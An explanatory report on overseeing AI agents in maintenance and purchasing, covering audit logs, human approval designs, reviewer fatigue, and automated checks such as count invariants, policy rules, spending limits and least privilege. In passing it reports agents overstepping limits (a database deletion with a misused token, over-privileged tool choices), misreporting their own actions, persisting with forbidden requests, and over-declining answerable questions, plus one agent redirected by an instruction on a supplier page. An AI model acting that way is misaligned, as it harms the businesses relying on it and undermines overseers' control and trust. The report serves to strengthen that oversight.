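| Who approved it, and what they saw | Nobody | Whether a person had a fair chance to stop it |

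The third row shows where the fault lies in the pump case. The agent asked for overdue jobs and the maintenance system returned every job, so the fault is in the API, and the vendor and the integrator who tested the connection should be questioned. If the query had no "overdue" filter, the questions would be for whoever chose and set up the model. A log that contains only the final order doesn't show which of these happened.

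The log has to keep a copy of the data the agent received. A link to the database isn't enough, because the records change as technicians close jobs. The log should also keep a copy of any approval screen. Without one, an entry such as "Approved by the planner, 10:42" makes the planner look careless even if the screen didn't show the order quantity.

Permissions need particular care because they affect who appears responsible for an action. If the agent logs in with the planner's account, the purchasing system will record that the planner ordered 400 seals. An entry such as "purchasing agent, at the planner's request" is fairer and just as easy to search. At PocketOS, the crucial fact was that the agent had used a token meant for managing web addresses, so the conduct of the people who had created, stored and issued the token was in question as well as the agent's.

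Companies also have to decide how long to keep all this. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The surplus seals could easily go unnoticed for longer than that. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person normally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation generally expires after ten years. When an action changes a record, a company could sensibly keep the log of that action for as long as it keeps the record, within the limits privacy law sets on storing staff data.

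The vendor may hold the most useful part of the log on its own servers. The directive's disclosure rules can help an injured technician obtain it, but they don't help a plant that is suing over a bad order, so the plant should negotiate the right to a copy of the log before it signs the contract.

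## Does it help to have a person approve each action?

A log shows what went wrong only after the seals have arrived. An approval step could stop the order before the supplier receives it, if the planner notices the problem in the few seconds before clicking "Approve".

### Five designs

Companies can involve a person at different points. The table applies five designs to the pump example, in which the maintenance system ignored the "overdue" filter and returned all 400 open work orders.

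| Design | What the reviewer sees | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | One tool call at a time | A search, a lookup and an order for 400 seals |
| Approve the plan | The intended steps, before the agent starts | "Find overdue pump work orders, count them, order one seal for each" |
| Approve only risky actions | The few actions that a rule or a model picks out | Probably only the order |
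| Review a sample afterwards | Some finished requests and their results | The order, if it is in the sample |
| Send the case to a specialist | The proposed action and the evidence for it | The order, in front of a buyer who knows how many seals the plant uses |

The plan in the second row contains no mistake. The fault appears only when the agent carries it out, so a planner could read the plan carefully and still approve it.

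*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines several of these designs in an agent that works in a web browser. The agent first writes a plan in plain English, which the user can edit and must accept. Developers label each type of action by whether the user could undo it. The agent always asks before an irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and never asks before a harmless one, such as scrolling. For anything in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Afterwards, the user can review the steps or ask questions about the answer.

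### How many bad actions do people stop?

Two experiments from August 2026 had very different results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The user's goals required 11 of the 18 actions the agent proposed. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond what those goals required.

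The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions they hadn't requested, taking about eight seconds over each decision. This figure only approximates how often they caught errors, because some participants may have welcomed the extra actions. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the second experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with Claude Code, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one of these prompts showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

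Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a planner spending the plant's money. Testers who click quickly probably also see more prompts, so the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between people as well as fatigue.

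Still, a plant probably resembles Anthropic's experiment more than Yan's. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were unrequested, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. If 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, a reviewer sees, on average, 49 correct actions for every wrong one.

### The time it takes

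Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and gets ten of them (2%) wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors stops six and misses four. At two minutes per action, the review takes nearly 17 hours a day, so the company would need at least two full-time reviewers. At ten seconds per action, it takes about 83 minutes.

The shorter review looks worthwhile if the catch rate stays at 60%, but the rate will probably fall, because ten seconds is enough time to read a quantity but not to open the work orders behind it. The table shows what happens if the rate falls to the levels Anthropic measured. The lower rows are only an illustration, because Anthropic's measurements came from testers judging commands rather than purchase orders.

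| Time per action | Errors caught | Total time per day | Errors let through per day | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 60% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 4 | 167 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 60% | 83 minutes | 4 | 14 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 13.6% | 83 minutes | 8.6 | 61 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 5% | 83 minutes | 9.5 | 167 minutes |

If the hurried reviewer catches 5% of errors, they spend as much time per error caught as the careful reviewer and miss more than twice as many errors.

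Reviewers also block correct actions. In Yan's study, the participants who reviewed every action rejected about 6% of the actions the task required. At that rate, a reviewer would wrongly block about 29 of the 490 correct actions each day, and someone would have to resolve those.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this trade-off with a simulated reviewer who tires. In the simulation, oversight improves at first as the reviewer sees more actions, then gets worse. Nobody has yet fitted this curve to real reviewers, so a plant can't use it to set a daily limit on approvals.

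### Do experienced users keep approving?

Many users switch off approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people new to Claude Code let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. By June 2026, a quarter of all interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed.

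Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they have not necessarily stopped supervising it. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Having a person approve each action works when a fault is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made an automatic test fail, but when faulty code passed the tests, they often missed the fault and were still highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A planner who relies on stepping in when something looks wrong would do badly with the pump order, because nothing visibly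 fails.

People who watch an agent constantly can still miss some of its actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on a split screen that showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight of them described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

Turning off approval can let an agent damage a user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of such damage and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the user saw a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because people rarely report sessions that go well.

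A long record of approvals is also poor evidence that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable. This makes sense if a company measures reliability by checking results, but not if it counts approvals, because an agent would then appear perfectly reliable whenever a planner approved everything.

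### Approving the plan in advance

Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and users seem to take that decision more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. But people also reject plans because they change their minds or prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't prove that the user found an error.

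*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the most detailed experiment on plan review, found that review could make results worse. In the experiment, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan before the agent started. Some could check each step as the agent carried it out, and then accept it, give feedback or choose a different action. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans contained a flaw.

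| Task | No involvement | Could edit the plan | Could check each step | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average correct | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

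Most of these differences, including those between the averages, may be due to chance, but three effects were clearer. Editing the plan helped with the currency task, where the agent had combined two transactions into one step and then carried out only one of them. With the alarm task, participants' edits made a sound plan worse. Checking each step helped with the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

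Participants were poor at telling good plans from bad ones. Among those who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the three flawed plans, the same share as trusted the three sound ones. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the credit card plan still worked most of the time. But the currency plan failed every time in these groups, and at least 80% trusted it. Some participants commented that the plans looked fine.

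The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, and used an awkward format that allowed only one action per main step. A current model would probably write better plans and cope better with clumsy edits. That wouldn't remove the problem with the pump order, where a correct plan relies on wrong data. As in the trip to Japan, a person could catch the error only by looking at what the agent found along the way.

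Plan approval is more useful for catching misunderstandings. If the planner had typed "order seals for the pump jobs" and the agent had planned to order seals for every open job, the planner could have added "overdue" before the agent ordered anything.

### Approving only the risky actions

Asking a person to approve fewer actions gives them more time for each decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how much harm each action could do and whether it could be undone.

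Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can shorten the reviewer's queue a great deal. Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a reviewer overseeing 500 actions a day would see four of them and could spend two minutes on each, or eight minutes in total. However, nearly half of those tool calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. An agent that makes purchases probably takes a larger share of irreversible actions.

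Whether an action can be undone is also a weak guide to the risk from silent errors. Anyone could reopen a wrongly closed work order in seconds, but only after finding out that an agent had closed it.

A spending limit also misses some errors. If the plant requires approval above $5,000 and seals cost $20 each, the mistaken order for 400 seals costs $8,000 and goes to a person, while the correct order for 60 costs $1,200 and needs no approval. The limit works well here, but it would not catch a wrongly closed work order, because closing one costs nothing.

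Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions either. For another group in Yan's experiment, a language model screened the actions first. It sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with three others. These participants made 10 decisions instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. They stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than the group that had to review every action.

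A third group set its own rules in advance. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide most cases as they arose. They then approved about two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about and stopped only about 40% of all unrequested actions. Yan could not establish why they approved so many. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, so a company can't judge an approval design by asking its users whether they feel in control.

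Rules about types of action can also fail to catch an agent that does a permitted thing too much. For example, an agent with permission to order seals could order 340 too many without breaking any rule. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

### Checking afterwards

People who review finished work aren't under pressure from an agent waiting for an answer, but they still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people in each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised the agent on three tasks and checked its results. Working with the agent, they got the price of annual aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts and a list of recipes wrong in 5 of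 10. Most of the faulty recipe lists were incomplete because the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant part of the page, and nothing in the lists showed that recipes were missing.

The researchers then built a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, participants found errors faster with it than with the original display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. In the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and the process behind the pump order would look reasonable too.

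A reviewer can check a sample of the actions afterwards instead of all of them. Suppose the model takes 500 actions a day, ten of which are errors, and a knowledgeable reviewer checks 50 chosen at random. At two minutes each, this takes 100 minutes a day. The sample contains one error on average, and the reviewer catches it 60% of the time, so about 9.4 of the ten daily errors go unnoticed.

As a way of stopping errors, this is hopeless. It is much better at revealing that a problem exists. Each error has a 10% chance of being in the sample and a 60% chance of discovery if it is, so it has a 6% chance of coming to light. Over five working days there are 50 errors, and the chance that the reviewer finds at least one is:

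1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Finding one error might be enough to fix all 50 if they came from the same ignored filter, but it would help much less if each had a different cause. The calculation also assumes the reviewer could recognise any of the errors. An error that leaves no trace in what the reviewer sees will stay hidden however large the sample is.

Sampling will underestimate a company's error rate because reviewers miss some errors. Over 20 days, the reviewer would check 1,000 actions containing about 20 errors and find about 12 of them, which suggests a rate of 1.2% instead of the true 2%. To correct the figure, the company needs to know what share of errors its reviewers miss.

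### Sending the case to someone else

The person who typed the request knows what they wanted but may not know if the result is right. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes permission (what an agent may do) from authority (who should judge a particular action). A planner may have permission to buy seals, but it is the buyer or storeroom manager who knows that the plant used 70 last year.

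Nobody seems to have measured how well approval by specialists works for agents in maintenance or purchasing. Specialists know more, but they also tend to discount good advice, and they are usually the busiest people in the plant. A specialist who gets 200 cases a day has too little time to check each one properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. These are sensible measures drawn from research on other kinds of automation, but the paper doesn't test them.

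A specialist also lacks some of the context. The buyer might reject an order for 400 seals that the planner needs for a major overhaul. The simplest arrangement is to send the buyer only unusual orders, along with the planner's request in its original wording.

### What the screen should show

A prompt that reads "Order 400 seals?" gives little to judge to a planner who doesn't already know the size of the backlog.

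The line "400 of 400 open work orders matched 'overdue'" shows the fault, because a filter normally removes something and it is very unlikely that every open pump job in the plant is late. The planner can see that this needs checking without knowing how APIs work or how many seals the plant normally buys.

Real products seldom show this much. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow the action. For the seal order, a useful screen could contain five lines:

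| Line on the screen | What the planner can judge |
|---|---|
| You asked for one seal for every overdue pump work order | Whether the agent is working on the right request |
| 400 of 400 open pump work orders matched "overdue" | Whether the filter did anything |
| Three of these jobs, chosen at random, with their due dates | Whether the results fit the request |
| 400 seals for $8,000; the plant bought 70 last year | Whether the size of the order is plausible |
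| The order goes to the supplier at 16:00 and can be cancelled until then | How much time there is to find out more |

The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

Ordinary code should fill in these figures from the company's records, because a model's account of its own work may be wrong. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the shopping cart contained only two.

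The harness has to run an extra search, without the "overdue" filter, to get the figure of 400 open work orders. Once it has both numbers, software can also compare them and hold the order without waiting for a person to notice the difference.

The screen also has to stay short. Participants in the same study found the full record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, with important details easy to miss. Five lines won't expose every error. If the agent had picked the part number of a different seal, for example, all five could look normal, so the screen for a purchase should probably also name the part and the pumps it fits.

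### When a click is a real check

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists four requirements for supervising a running agent: a limit on what the agent may do, a checkpoint that depends on the risk, an independent basis for judgement, and the power to stop the action. The planner who sees "Order 400 seals?" has the checkpoint and the power to stop the order, but has no independent basis for judgement because the screen shows only the agent's own conclusion.

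Approval can also be meaningless if the agent asks for it too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking after an irreversible action only notifies the user. If the agent sends a purchase order for seals and then asks the planner to confirm it, the supplier may already have packed them.

Approval is a real check only when the reviewer sees evidence that could contradict the agent, knows enough to interpret it, has time to read it and can stop the action without being penalised for the delay. If any of these conditions is missing, approval mostly records the planner's consent, which may matter in a dispute but won't prevent a mistaken order for 340 surplus seals.

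A company can test which kind it has by giving its reviewers a practice session of 100 past requests, five with known errors, and counting how many of the five they find at their normal working speed. Keeping the test separate from live work avoids the loss of trust that Bainbridge expected from artificial failures. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so if they find only one of the five, the company should assume that its approval step stops very few errors.

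## Which automatic checks catch errors the user cannot see?

The harness can detect that all 400 open work orders matched "overdue" and hold the order for seals without asking the planner. Unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't get tired, but it catches only the kinds of error that somebody has written a check for.

### A sum that must come out right

An invariant is a relation that must hold if a system has answered correctly, so a breach proves an error. One invariant for counts is:

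N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Here N is the number of records the system reports, A means "open pump work order" and B means "overdue". Every open job is either overdue or not, so the counts for the two groups must add up to the total. A correct system reports 60 overdue jobs and 340 others, which add up to 400. The system in the pump example ignores the "overdue" filter in both searches, so it reports 400 for each group, which add up to 800. The harness can therefore detect that at least one of the counts is wrong without having the right answer.

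Dip and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech built this test into a harness called SilentGuard. They first sent 15 public research APIs requests containing plausible mistakes. Ten APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search with the success code 200. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, for example, reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Six of the 14 APIs they could test for page limits silently returned fewer records than requested, and three ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. Eleven of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

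SilentGuard runs the test after every filtered count, once for each condition. A search for jobs that are open, overdue and on a pump has three conditions, so it needs six extra queries. If the test fails, the harness repeats the request once. If the test fails again, the harness removes the count from the reply before the model receives it. The model can then try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined. The harness rejects any count that hasn't passed the test, and after two rejections it answers "cannot be determined" itself.

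The harness can check a list more directly by reading its records. In the pump example, it would read the due dates on the 400 work orders and find 340 that hadn't passed. But this can't reveal missing records. If the system returned only 50 of the 60 overdue jobs, the harness would find no error.

### Where the sum fails

Suppose the maintenance system's "overdue" filter reads the wrong date field, such as the planned start instead of the deadline. The system reports 90 overdue jobs and 310 others. These add up to the expected total of 400, so the count check passes and the agent orders 90 seals.

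Dip and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem, an API that gave false counts designed to add up. The full check caught 2.8% of them. No check that relies only on a system's own answers can detect an error that is consistent across all of them. The plant would need a second source, such as a count the planner makes by reading the deadlines.

The sum can also fail when the system's answer is correct. Many databases treat a job with no due date as neither overdue nor not overdue. If ten of the 340 other jobs have no date, a correct system reports 60 and 330, which add up to 390 instead of 400, so the harness rejects the correct count of 60. A third query for jobs without a date would fix this, since 60 + 330 + 10 = 400, but SilentGuard doesn't include one. Maintenance records have so many empty fields that a plant would probably need it. The sum can also fail if a technician closes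 a job between queries. It held for all 25 live queries the researchers tried, but that is too few to show how often such false alarms would occur.

### Why a warning is not enough

In the main experiment, agents counted the records that met two or three conditions in a simulated catalogue, which ignored or misapplied part of the request. The table shows averages for seven models that anyone can download.

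| What the harness did after a failed check | Wrong answers, faulty catalogue | Range across models | Correct answers, sound catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warned the model and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The extra counts are essential because a wrong count looks exactly like a right one. When a second model judged each result without seeing the extra counts, and the harness blocked the results it rejected, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When the judge could see them, 6.1% were wrong.

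Agents often ignored this evidence when they were free to do so. When the judge's verdict was only advice, they reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs the judge had flagged. They had noticed the problem. After a warning from the harness, their stated confidence fell to less than half its usual level and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents still tended to give a number.

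A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" made the warning much more effective. Without evidence from the check, a similar instruction left 73.3% of answers wrong, because the models had nothing to indicate when it applied. Even with the evidence, one model gave a wrong answer in 59% of runs. Withholding the count worked for every model, which matters to a plant whose vendor changes models every few months.

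Newer models also needed the check. Across three GPT-5.6 models, withholding reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%, and the models answered 98.1% of questions correctly when the catalogue worked. When the researchers told the models to run the same test themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers with a working catalogue also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models seem to have declined most questions, including those they could have answered. Genentech does not allow the researchers to release the records of these runs, so outsiders can't check them.

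### The cost in unanswered questions

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. With a faulty catalogue, 95.8% of its responses were "cannot be determined", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

The loss of correct answers looks smaller when most requests meet no fault. If a quarter of requests meet one, Dip and colleagues calculate that unguarded agents answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers fall from about 22 to 2, while correct ones fall only from about 68 to 65. A planner who is told that the number of overdue jobs cannot be determined has to open the list and count, which is far less trouble than returning 340 seals.

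The losses were greater for lists. On fault types that the researchers devised after finishing the method, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists fell from 56.7% to 7.1%.

A harness can try to repair a bad count by calculating it another way, but the new count may also be wrong. This method gave the right count in 57.3% of runs with the faults it was designed for. On 216 tasks with new types of fault, it returned 102 wrong counts, compared with 53 for SilentGuard. It had labelled 49 of the 102 as verified, so a planner would have no reason to question them.

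SilentGuard worked less well on real APIs. Agents used nine public APIs to answer questions, working from documentation in which the researchers had changed one filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The sum contributed almost nothing in this test. SilentGuard also compares each parameter with the API's published list and rejects unknown names, and this check alone did just as well, with 21.0% wrong answers. The rejection message lists the permitted names, so the agent can often correct its request instead of giving up.

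The parameter check doesn't help when an API takes all its filters as a single line of text. At one such database, 57% of answers were still wrong, whereas none were at ChEMBL, which has a separate parameter for each filter. The check also misses a bad value in a valid field. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for one API, every answer was wrong despite the check. The researchers then had the harness repeat the search with a different date. If the count stayed the same, the API had probably ignored the date, and the harness withheld the count. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but 77.1% of answers became "cannot be determined".

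### Checking a diagnosis against fixed rules

IBM's Condition Insight, which summarises the condition of equipment, compares the language model's assessment with explicit rules, because simple arithmetic cannot show whether a pump needs attention. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works.

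Ordinary code first turns the raw records into a short file of evidence. For example, a pump's hour meter should only go up, so the code subtracts each reading from the next. A negative difference means someone reset or replaced the meter, and a long run of zeros means the pump stood idle. The code flags unusually large differences as abnormal. Other code counts work orders by type and matches their descriptions to known ways the equipment can fail.

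The model receives only a file of evidence about the equipment. It classifies the equipment as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and writes an explanation and recommendations. A separate program classifies the same evidence using written rules about factors such as delayed work orders, emergency repairs and alerts. The system compares the two verdicts, and its developers use disagreements to find reasoning errors and improve the instructions.

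The model agreed with the rules for 70% of the equipment when given general instructions, and for 91% when the instructions spelled out the rules. When the evidence contained only work orders and basic equipment details, the same change in instructions raised agreement from 68% to 89%.

A diagnosis can agree with the rules and still be wrong. The detailed instructions contained the same criteria as the rules, so the improvement mainly shows that the model can follow those criteria. If technicians never record that a pump leaks, both the model and the rules may classify the pump as normal. The study did not compare the verdicts with engineers' diagnoses or with later breakdowns.

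Preparing the evidence also seemed to make the explanations more reliable. Another model judged 21.4% of statements unsupported when the first model received raw records, and 0.3% when it received the prepared file. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which checked statements only against the prepared file, so a true detail that appeared only in the raw records could count as unsupported.

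IBM tried the system on about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites, and the system labeled a substantial share "Not Enough Data". Practitioners estimated that gathering the same information by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes per machine, whereas the system takes 15 to 30 seconds. The comparison leaves out the time a person needs to check the summary. That person is also the main safeguard, since the system only gives advice and changes no records. This would change if the software started creating work orders with little user intervention, as IBM has announced for Maximo's condition summaries.

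### Checks on changes

The checks described so far apply to what an agent reads. Other checks apply when it changes a record or places an order. The table shows how each of these would handle the order for 400 seals at $20 apiece.

| Check | Effect on the order for 400 seals | Errors it misses | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed fields | None, because 400 is a valid whole number | Wrong values of the right type | Vendor or integrator |
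| Policy rules | Blocks it only if a rule covers seals per job | Anything without a rule | The department that owns the policy |
| Quantity or spending limit | Blocks it if the limit is below 400 seals or $8,000 | Wrong orders below the limit | Purchasing department |
| Least privilege | None, because the agent needs permission to buy seals | Misuse of permissions the job requires | System administrator |
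| Separation of duties | Stops it if the second party counts the jobs independently | Errors in data that both parties use | Finance department |
| Reading the record back | None, because the system stored 400 as requested | A wrong request that the system saved correctly | Integrator |
| Drafts | Holds it until other checks have run | Whatever those checks miss | Integrator and purchasing department |
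| Reversible changes | Allows a cancellation if someone notices in time | Errors nobody notices | Integrator and the owner of the record |

A typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or a code from a list. Adding the permitted codes to the schema nearly eliminated some errors in the SilentProbe tests. When Dip and colleagues made agents use typed fields with the nine public APIs, 28.6% of answers were still wrong, somewhat more than with the parameter check.

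### Rules that run before the change

An ERP system enforces some rules itself, but Ivanov and colleagues note that it leaves most business logic to the agent. A company can write some of that logic as code that checks each change before it takes effect. In ERP-Bench, a minimum-margin check would have blocked the order for five sound-absorbing panels because its margin was too low.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured how such rules affected customer-service agents at a simulated airline. The booking software carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbade it. Of the failures the researchers observed, 78% left a wrong record without producing an error. The researchers wrote four policy rules as code that read the database before each change and either allowed the change or blocked it and explained why. With these rules,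 GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat found almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

The rules varied greatly in quality:

| Rule | Changes blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only bookings that qualify | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
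| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |
| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 2 |

The baggage rule was wrong 40 times out of 42, although it came from the same policy document as the others. Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation rule. Even after a correct block, the task sometimes failed because some agents kept repeating the forbidden request.

Reddy and colleagues also tried the approach on a simulated shop whose software already enforced its own policies. The extra rules did not help there, and a bug in one of them blocked corrected requests that the shop would have accepted. A company that can change its ERP system is better off putting the rule there, where it also applies to staff and other agents.

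### Limits on quantity and spending

A limit is the easiest rule to write, and it works even when nobody knows why the agent made a mistake. *Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. The per-payment limit would stop the order for 400 seals, but not two $4,000 orders for 200 seals each. The monthly limit would also allow those two orders, but it would cap the total loss for the month.

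A spending limit on each order can fail to stop repeated errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees and places forty bad ones because it followed an instruction on a supplier's catalogue page. Every order is within the agent's permissions, and without an overall limit, the forty orders could cost up to two million rupees.

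The harness has to check the agent's spending limit when the agent commits the money. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company lowers its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent read its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

*APEX* (2026) tested a spending limit on agents that pay for access to APIs. The software blocked requests that exceeded the budget, which reduced total spending by 27.3% and let only 52.8% of requests through. The limit held, but these results don't show whether the blocked purchases were mistakes. A limit that is too low can stop a plant from buying a part it urgently needs.

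For spare parts, a limit based on normal use is probably more helpful than one based on price. The plant bought 70 seals last year, so it could block any order for more than twice that number, or 140. But someone should review the limit each year, because one faulty order for 400 seals in the purchase history would raise the next limit to at least 800.

### Permissions and second parties

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. It would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because a token that could only manage web addresses could not have deleted a database.

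Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that could choose between tools with different levels of access. Most of the models sometimes picked a more powerful tool than they needed, and they did this much more often after another tool had failed. Some, including GPT-5.2, picked an unnecessarily powerful tool in fewer than 10% of cases. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), which appears to cite the same research, six of the eleven did so in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios.

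Training can reduce errors in which a model exceeds the authority a task requires. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid these errors, which fell from 4.56% to 0.79% on tasks held back from training. Tu and Tu still recommend blocking forbidden actions in software, because the trained model sometimes attempted them.

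Permissions may need to be narrower than a whole tool. For example, Oracle's Work Order Builder uses one tool to find, create and update work orders, so a company can't limit an agent to looking them up just by choosing which tools it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends limits on the details of each call, such as the recipient or amount, on the data the agent receives, and on what it can pass to another agent. A company could then let an agent change a work order's priority but not close it.

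Separation of duties means that whoever prepares a change can't also approve it. The rule has to apply in the API as well as on the screen, because an agent may never use the screen. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, applies it in both. When a payment in *Provable Compliance* needs two approvers, the software checks that both approved exactly the same transaction, so nobody can change the amount between approvals.

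Several agents can also undermine this separation together. If one agent can add suppliers, another can pay them, and a supervisor agent directs both, the supervisor in effect controls both steps. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes analysing permissions across all of a company's agents before the company deploys them.

A second check adds little if it relies on the same data. Another agent that compares the seal order with the search results will find 400 work orders and 400 seals. The usual accounting check, which compares the purchase order with the delivery note and the invoice, will find 400 on all three. The second check needs a different source, such as the number of seals the storeroom issued last year.

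### Reading the record back

After a change, the harness can read the record again and compare it with the request. With the tool in IBM's Maximo tutorial, for example, this would reveal a service request that Maximo stored with normal priority when the agent had asked for high priority.

Reading back also prevents duplicates. Suppose an agent sends a purchase order for 60 seals and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the agent sends the order again, the plant may get 120. A harness can avoid this by checking whether the purchasing system already has the order before resending it.

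Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested the effect of a check before each retry, using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks: activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. When faults were most frequent, agents that retried without the check duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. With the check, they did so in 20% of runs on both tasks. The share of customer accounts activated correctly rose from 64% to 100%.

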